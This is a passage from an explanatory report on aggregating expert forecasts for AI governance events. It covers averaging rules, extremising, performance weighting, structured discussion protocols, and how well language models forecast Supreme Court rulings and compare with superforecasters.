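An expert with an extreme view has much more influence on the geometric mean than on the mean or median. If the expert who said 5% had said 0.1%, the mean would fall by one point and the median would stay the same, but the geometric mean would fall from 21% to 11%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other experts said, so an organiser should set a minimum answer, such as 1%.

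The mean has a different weakness, which is that random errors tend to pull it towards 50%. If a bill's true chance is 3%, a careless expert can overestimate it by 40 points but can't underestimate it by more than three. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured this effect in forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. A month before the outcome, averaging untrained volunteers' probabilities improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07 by removing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. Taking the median almost eliminated the added bias, as did averaging on a stretched scale much like the one used for odds.

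They also varied group size from 5 to 75. Averaging probabilities from larger groups of untrained volunteers helped only a little, so a panel of five can get most of the benefit.

For the AI bill, using any of the first three rules matters more than which one is used. If the bill's true chance is 20%, using the mean adds 0.005 to the expected Brier score, while picking an expert at random adds 0.047. Extremising matters more to a client's decision than the choice among those three rules. A company that should start preparing if the chance is above 15% would prepare under any of the three, but not under extremising, which gives 12%.

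### When should a client extremise?

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who sees it land heads once should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be two thirds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. But if they saw different flips and both landed heads, the right answer is three quarters, according to *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). Averaging the two forecasts would give too low a probability because each expert has evidence the other lacks. Moving from two thirds to three quarters is the same as extremising with an exponent of about 1.6.

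Two analysts who have each spoken to a different undecided senator are like the experts who saw different flips. Two analysts who have read the same news report about one senator are like experts who saw the same flip.

Extremising also requires choosing a probability to move the forecast away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give tomorrow a 30% chance of rain on average, they have found evidence for rain, so the forecast should move up rather than down towards zero. Extremising the panel's 21% away from the 25% base rate for bills that a committee has reported gives 20%, whereas extremising it away from 50% gives 12%.

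This version can go badly wrong when experts neglect the base rate. If the same five people had given the same answers about a newly introduced bill, for which the base rate is about 1.7%, extremising would give a forecast of 52%. It would treat the whole gap between the base rate and the experts' 21% as evidence, when much of it might be error.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to harm. Extremising has also worked on real forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used a rule with one adjustable number to combine more than 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical events. The rule beat several common alternatives.

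The benefit seems to depend on who is forecasting. Satopää and colleagues (2022) tested a method that estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement is noise and usually pushes the average away from 50%. It did better than averaging for large groups of untrained volunteers, but only about as well as the best kind of averaging for groups of five. For superforecasters, no method was clearly better than the others. The method did worse than averaging when nearly everyone in the group had worked on the same team, probably because teammates had already shared what they knew.

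Nobody has run this comparison with lawyers or policy analysts forecasting AI governance events, and the evidence on similar professionals is mixed. Extremising would have improved the forecasts of the overcautious Canadian intelligence analysts, but it might have worsened those of overconfident litigators and national security officials. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that the exponent is another number the analyst must choose. Without a track record to estimate it from, a client is safer not extremising the combined odds.

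### How attorneys use a second opinion

Lawyers often ask a colleague what a case is worth, which gives them two estimates to combine. *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts* (Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues, 2011) tested how well pairs of experienced trial attorneys and pairs of law students combine such estimates. The participants estimated what juries had awarded in real cases, in dollars rather than probabilities. The mediator Mathie (2016), in *A second opinion can be helpful … or not*, reports that the six cases came from California and had verdicts from $35,000 to $4.25 million.

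Working alone, the attorneys were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For a $100,000 verdict, that means an estimate of $41,000 or $244,000. After they saw their partner's estimate and could revise their own, a typical estimate improved to $48,000 or $210,000.

The attorneys would have done better still by averaging the two estimates, but only 5.5% of them did. In 53% of cases they ignored their partner's estimate, and on average they moved 20% of the way towards it, while law students moved a third of the way. The attorneys were better than the students at recognising which estimates were accurate, so they had some reason to be selective, but they relied on that ability too much.

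The researchers then required each pair of attorneys to agree on a single figure. This improved their accuracy about as much as averaging would have. When the attorneys gave individual estimates again, they kept much but not all of the improvement.

Averaging helps most when one estimate is too high and the other too low. Attorneys' first estimates were too low 63% of the time, so if their errors were independent, the verdict would fall between the two estimates in about 47% of pairs. Students' estimates were too low 87% of the time, which would reduce that figure to 23%. A shared tendency to guess low therefore limits how much a second estimate helps. Even so, the average of all the students' estimates was more accurate than a typical attorney's estimate.

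Jacobson and colleagues found that the first extra opinion brought the largest gain. Mathie advises lawyers not to reveal their own estimate when asking a colleague for one, because the colleague may anchor on it. Mathie also advises against asking a partner whose practice is very similar.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All the rules so far treat the experts equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke developed what is now called the classical model, which gives some experts more weight than others. Analysts have mostly used it for scientific and engineering risks. Each expert answers numerical test questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

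The first score measures calibration. The expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The score is the probability that an expert with perfectly calibrated ranges would, by chance, do at least as badly as this one did. With ten questions and errors split evenly between too high and too low, a standard approximation gives these scores:

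| True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

The second score measures information, and narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. An expert with two misses would therefore get over 400 times the weight of an equally informative expert with six. If the experts who gave the AI bill 10%, 20% and 40% had weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the other two fell below the cut-off, the combined forecast would be 17%.

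*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. When the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in 32 studies. That is an easy test, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies.

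That result depends on how much a client values narrow ranges. On the questions held back, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative but only about 75% as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones. They scored higher overall because the researchers multiplied the two scores. A client who cared only about calibration would have chosen equal weights.

Earlier tests were less favourable to weighting. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a clear advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is unfair to weighting, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that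 expert's weight in the forecast for that same question. They also found large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and earlier published ones.

The critics Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that differences between experts are too hard to measure reliably. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite a later analysis in which performance weighting did better in 54 of 73 studies. They also tested it on yes/no geopolitical questions, which are closer to AI governance events, and found a slight improvement that could have been due to chance.

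Nearly all these tests were run on the test questions themselves, because the quantities that the experts were hired to estimate usually remained unknown. For AI governance events, a client eventually learns the outcome, such as whether a bill passed. A few years of records could therefore show whether weights based on test questions improve the real forecasts.

For AI law, questions about what a statute says would be a poor test, since they measure legal knowledge. It would be better to ask for ranges on how institutions behave:

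- How many of the AI bills introduced in a state this year will a committee approve?
- How many days will pass between a court hearing on an AI law and the ruling?
- What share of the bills on a governor's desk will the governor veto?
- How many comments will an agency receive on a proposed AI rule?

The questions should have answers that are not yet known but will be within a few months, so that nobody can look them up. Ten such questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time has an 83% chance of missing at least four of the ten, compared with about 1% for a calibrated expert. Smaller calibration errors would take many more questions to detect. We also don't know whether lawyers who give good ranges for numbers of days or bills give good probabilities for rulings.

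Checking experts' accuracy is worthwhile even without Cooke's weights. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Judging experts by their written reasoning is probably a poor substitute for this check. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found that people's ratings of forecasters' explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. The raters favoured long explanations, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. Forecasters' accuracy in the previous year was the best guide to their accuracy in the next.

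### Should the experts talk to each other?

Averaging doesn't correct misunderstandings. If the expert who gave the AI bill a 60% chance thought it only had to pass one chamber, a five-minute conversation would improve the forecast more than any formula. But in an open meeting, a senior lawyer may sway everyone else.

The Delphi method is meant to avoid this by keeping experts anonymous and apart. They answer a questionnaire, a facilitator shows them the group's answers, and they answer again. Their answers usually converge, but Hanea and colleagues note that convergence doesn't always make the answers more accurate. Delphi seems to work better when experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

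The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", lets experts talk to each other without requiring them to agree. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards each gives a second estimate privately, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

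Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in the same intelligence tournament as the Good Judgment Project, with 150 participants in groups of about ten and 155 questions. Most participants who changed their estimates had better average Brier scores after the discussion. But there was no control group that answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again. People who posted more comments and sources were also more accurate, perhaps because they were more diligent.

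*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the IDEA protocol did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Discussion makes experts' errors more alike, but *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that this effect was fairly small and that greater accuracy made up for it.

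The attorneys estimating verdicts did no better by agreeing on a figure than by averaging their estimates. They had read the same case materials, so they may have had little to tell each other. Experts on a bill often have different sources, so discussion may be more useful to them.

Participants also became more confident after discussion, but those who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. An organiser therefore shouldn't give extra weight to the expert who seems surest.

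### Mixing policy experts and superforecasters

Policy experts may know that a committee chair plans to attach a bill to a spending package. Superforecasters are more likely to start from the base rate and keep revising their forecasts. The two groups may also make different errors, which would make combining their forecasts more useful.

Suppose policy experts and superforecasters are all typically off by 15 points, and the correlation between two people's errors is 0.5 if they belong to the same group and 0.1 if they don't. The mean of five policy experts would be off by 11.6 points, that of ten policy experts by 11.1, and that of three policy experts and two superforecasters by 9.6. The correlations are invented, but they show why replacing two of the five policy experts with superforecasters can reduce the error more than adding five more policy experts.

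Few studies compare skilled forecasters with experts fairly. In the only study technicalities and colleagues found that compared a crowd of each, the forecasters were about 3% more accurate. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

The reviewers were 33% confident that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters. They also suspected that expertise matters more in technical fields such as machine learning. This fits the record of forecasts of AI test scores, where experts did less badly than superforecasters, but neither point is about AI law. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to the review that using both groups gives the best results. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in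 that answer, though the arithmetic of correlated errors supports it.

### A procedure for the five-person panel

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step has some support. Most of that support comes from geopolitics.

1. Choose three policy experts who use different sources, including a supporter and an opponent of the bill, and two superforecasters. This reduces shared errors. Where records exist, use them to choose people, which worked well for the crowds forecasting Supreme Court cases.

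2. Give everyone the same written question and the 25% base rate for bills that a committee has reported. Satopää and colleagues recommend starting from base rates, especially for distant events, because averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

3. Ask for private estimates before anyone sees another person's. This avoids the anchoring that Mathie warns about. The panel answers 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

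4. Share the numbers and the reasons, and hold a discussion with a facilitator, as in the IDEA protocol. Suppose the two highest forecasters turn out to have relied on the same staffer, who expects the bill to join a spending package. The two lowest hadn't heard about the package.

5. Ask for private estimates again, so that nobody has to give way in public. The panel now answers 8%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

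6. Take the geometric mean of the odds, with equal weights and a minimum of 1%. The result is 19%. The mean is 21% and the median is 20%, so the choice of rule makes little difference here. If the results were far apart, the organiser should find out whether one extreme answer was responsible. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median was much more accurate than a typical participant, so it is a good fallback.

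7. Don't extremise. The experts have just shared their evidence, and nobody knows whether this panel is too cautious or too confident.

8. Give the client the 19% together with the range from 8% to 35% and the reasons for it. The panel's views are closer together than before, but that doesn't prove they are closer to the truth.

9. Record both rounds of estimates and the result under each rule. After about 50 mostly unrelated events, the organiser can check whether discussion helped, whether some experts deserve more weight and whether an exponent other than 1 would have improved the forecasts. Any new weights or exponent should then prove themselves on later events before the client relies on them.

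## Can language models replace or assist the experts?

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability in minutes. Nobody seems to have scored these models on AI governance events as a category, so the evidence again comes mostly from Supreme Court cases and general forecasting contests.

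### A model trained on Supreme Court votes

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict how each justice would vote, using cases from the terms that began between 2010 and 2023. For each case, other language models turned the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of oral argument into a list of features, such as the legal rule at stake and how often each justice questioned each side. Stiglitz left out news commentary and the date of the decision, so each forecast used only information available when oral argument ended.

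For each justice, the model estimated the probability of a vote to reverse. A simulation then drew the justices' votes 10,000 times and counted how often a majority voted to reverse. The simulation had to account for the tendency of justices' votes to be correlated. If each of nine justices has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority is 73% when they vote independently but only 60% when they always agree.

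The test was the term that began in October 2024:

| Forecaster | Cases right | Individual votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| The same model trained without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| Predicting "reverse" every time | 73% | 65% |
| The FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 80% |

The model got 46 of 56 cases right, five more than always predicting reversal. All of that lead came from the nine cases in which it predicted that the Court would affirm, where it was right seven times and wrong twice. Coin tosses would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time. With so few cases, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%, a range that includes the accuracy of both the crowd and always predicting reversal. Still, the model had a harder task than the crowd, whose members could revise their predictions until the Court ruled.

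Without oral argument, the model got 40 cases right, one fewer than the simple rule. The written arguments and the lower court's decision helped it predict individual votes, but in this term they didn't help it predict which side would win. So a company that wants a forecast when a lawsuit begins, long before any hearing, shouldn't expect 82% accuracy. Oral argument raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, but made almost no difference for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

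Unlike most earlier studies of the Court, this one scored probabilities. The model's Brier score was 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. Stiglitz compares the score on votes with the 0.35 that results from giving every vote a 100% chance of being for reversal, but that baseline is easy to beat. Giving every case a probability of reversal equal to the term's actual rate of 73% would have scored 0.20, and the model's score on cases was about a fifth lower than that.

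Its calibration was good. For individual votes, its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average. For case outcomes, its probabilities were, if anything, too cautious. It gave reversal an average probability of 65%, and every prediction it made with at least 75% confidence was correct. A client could use such probabilities more safely than the yes/no predictions of the 2002 experts, though one term can't show that the calibration will last.

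The results by subject suggest that reading the documents may help with judicial power cases, on which the 2002 statistical model had failed. Stiglitz's model got 11 of 12 right, while always predicting reversal would have got nine. But it got only six of ten criminal procedure cases right. It also missed *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban.

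### Models without special training

Most clients will use a general model rather than build their own. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four such models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case.

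The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. The usual measures of accuracy can hide this mistake. A model might predict that six conservative justices will vote to reverse and three liberals will vote to affirm. If the Court reverses unanimously, the model has the winner and two thirds of the votes right, but it has misjudged what the case was about. Stiglitz's figures for the 2024 term list 23 unanimous decisions and only nine 6–3 decisions.

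This error could matter for AI laws, because a lawsuit between a technology company and a state looks political even when the ruling depends on procedure, as it largely did in the Minnesota case over fake nude images. A client using a model to forecast a similar case could first ask for the probability that the court will avoid the constitutional question, and then ask who will win.

While the Supreme Court was considering *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about cellphone-location records, National Law Review published a small experiment with three commercial AI products designed for legal work: CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later accepted Chatrie's argument by 6–3.

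The three products correctly predicted a reversal, unlike reporters who had expected the opposite outcome after the oral argument. But three correct predictions in one case are weak evidence, because the Court has historically ruled for the party bringing the appeal at least 66% of the time, as Feldman (2026) notes in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* The products may also share some underlying models, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three independent lawyers.

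### Has the model already seen the answer?

One clear strength of the *Chatrie* experiment was that the products made their predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Language models learn from text that includes news reports and court opinions, so a model tested on a case decided before its training ended may recall the result instead of forecasting it. This is called contamination.

Contamination can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on its real forecasts, but has memorized the outcomes of 30 out of 100 test cases and gives those outcomes 100%, its overall score improves to 0.14. Telling the model to ignore those outcomes may not solve the problem, since people given the same instruction in hindsight experiments still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

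Stiglitz mentions a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of the 2023 term's cases, close to the human crowd's result. That term ended in mid-2024, so the result is hard to interpret for any model trained on later text. Stiglitz's own test is cleaner, because Meta released Llama 3.1 before the test term began. However, Stiglitz prepared the case features with what the article calls frontier models, which may be a weakness. If one of those models had access to information about a ruling, it might have emphasized the issue that decided the case. Stiglitz is also publishing live predictions for the following term, which avoids this problem.

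Web searches can also leak answers. A legislature's page about a bill may predate the vote but now show that the governor signed it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system called the AIA Forecaster that scored 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If the leaks were spread at random, a forecast based on 40 search results would have about an even chance of including one. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, which they acknowledged was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

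The wording of a question can also give away information. If someone writes test questions in December about whether a governor vetoed certain AI bills, the questions reveal that the bills reached the governor. A model asked in March would have had to forecast that as well.

The solution is to write the questions and record the forecasts before the events happen. This means waiting for the results, and newer models may replace the tested ones in the meantime. The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested are all more than a year old, so current models may not make the same errors.

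### Models against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model on the test, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Nine months later, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

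The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems like this.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from regularly published figures such as share prices. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and are closer to AI governance events. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions too, which no named system had done before.

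Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had made their forecasts in 2024. The institute therefore has to compare people and current models on different questions, adjusting statistically for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are important to their usual method.

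For market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the leaderboard. Among those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

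Parity on market questions may therefore mean that people and language models are both about as accurate as the market price. This is less helpful for AI laws, because a client may ask about a minor state bill that nobody trades on, or one whose price reflects only a few thousand dollars in bets.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having its Pro Forecasters compete against AI systems, or bots, on new questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports the latest results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. A score of zero would mean that the team of the ten best bots had matched the team of Pros:

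| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were really better. Some people still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. Choosing the right bots also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Similarly, the majority vote of all FantasySCOTUS players predicted Supreme Court decisions less accurately than a small group with good records did.

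These contests mix politics with many other subjects, so they don't show how good the bots are at forecasting laws. De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but has since changed position. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) pointed to another Metaculus contest in which a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

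Interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a narrower test of whether AI can forecast what an institution will do. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* found that an AI system forecast these decisions as well as the market but no better, and that its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it at slightly over 90% and the AI at one point put it below 90%. Good Judgment presents this as evidence of superior human judgement, but it is very weak evidence of who forecasts better, because even a forecast of 88% would have had a Brier score of only 0.014.

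Conditional forecasts are a larger gap. Alexander lists them among the questions on which AI's ability is still unclear. Policymakers often want these forecasts, for example of how an AI safety law would change the chance of a serious accident. A model that is excellent at forecasting whether the law will pass could still be poor at forecasting its effects.

### Forecasting with a model's help

An expert who consults a model can combine the model's broad knowledge with information it lacks, such as a conversation with a committee's staff. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested whether such help improves forecasts. They asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI assistant as they wished. One group's assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and a second group's was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates.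 The control group had an older model that did not give numerical predictions.

Both of the newer assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Oddly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. Without one unusual question that affected the comparison, the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. Some of the benefit may have come from having any number to start from, or from discussing the question at all.

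The researchers found no consistent evidence that assistance mainly helped weaker forecasters, or that it made the crowd less accurate by making people's forecasts more alike. However, the study used only six questions, and the participants weren't lawyers or policy experts answering questions about their own field. An experienced lawyer might ignore the assistant, as the trial attorneys in the verdict experiment mostly ignored their partners' estimates.

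If every expert on a small panel consults the same model, the panel's average forecast could still get worse even as each expert improves. Suppose five experts are each typically off by 15 percentage points, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.1. The mean of their forecasts is then typically off by 7.9 points. If a shared model reduces each expert's typical error to 12 points but raises the correlation to 0.6, the mean is typically off by 9.9 points. These figures are invented, but the risk exists whenever several experts adopt the same mistaken reading of a bill.

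Using different models only partly reduces this risk. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

It is safer to collect the experts' private estimates first and treat the model as a sixth member of the panel. If the model is typically off by 12 points and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each expert's, the mean of all six forecasts is off by 7.3 points, less than for the experts alone. Another 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues provides some experimental support for keeping the forecasts separate. Two models improved by 17% to 28% when they revised their forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging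 the original human and machine forecasts was more accurate.

### Which tasks to hand over

The evidence is strongest for letting a model make a first estimate, especially on questions with public information and a deadline a few months away. The organiser should choose a system with a good record on live questions where possible, and should record whether it had access to a market price, because averaging its forecast with a price it had already seen could count the same information twice. For a Supreme Court case, the estimate needs updating after oral argument.

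Searching for base rates is another good candidate for help from a language model. The results on dataset questions show that AI systems can forecast well from organised historical figures, but the records needed for AI governance are messier. For example, to work out how often a governor vetoes bills that members of the governor's own party oppose, someone has to decide which bills count. A model could compile the list, with a source for each bill, and a person could check 20 entries chosen at random. If one entry in ten is wrong, the check has an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

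The case for having language models draft questions rests more on current practice than on experiments. Good Judgment uses AI to help generate questions, with people involved throughout its client work. A model could also check a draft question by listing borderline events, such as a voluntary testing scheme or a law that covers AI only in part. Two lawyers could then classify those events independently, and any disagreement would show where to revise the wording. This would cost little, and bad suggestions do no harm if the lawyers reject them.

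Experts should keep the questions that depend on private information and make the final decision about what counts as a similar case. They may know, before it is public, that a sponsor is about to withdraw a bill or that a settlement is close. But the tournament results don't support letting an expert overrule the model just because its number feels wrong. An organiser can ask the expert to write down the fact the model missed, record the forecast before and after the change, and check after 50 events whether the changes helped.
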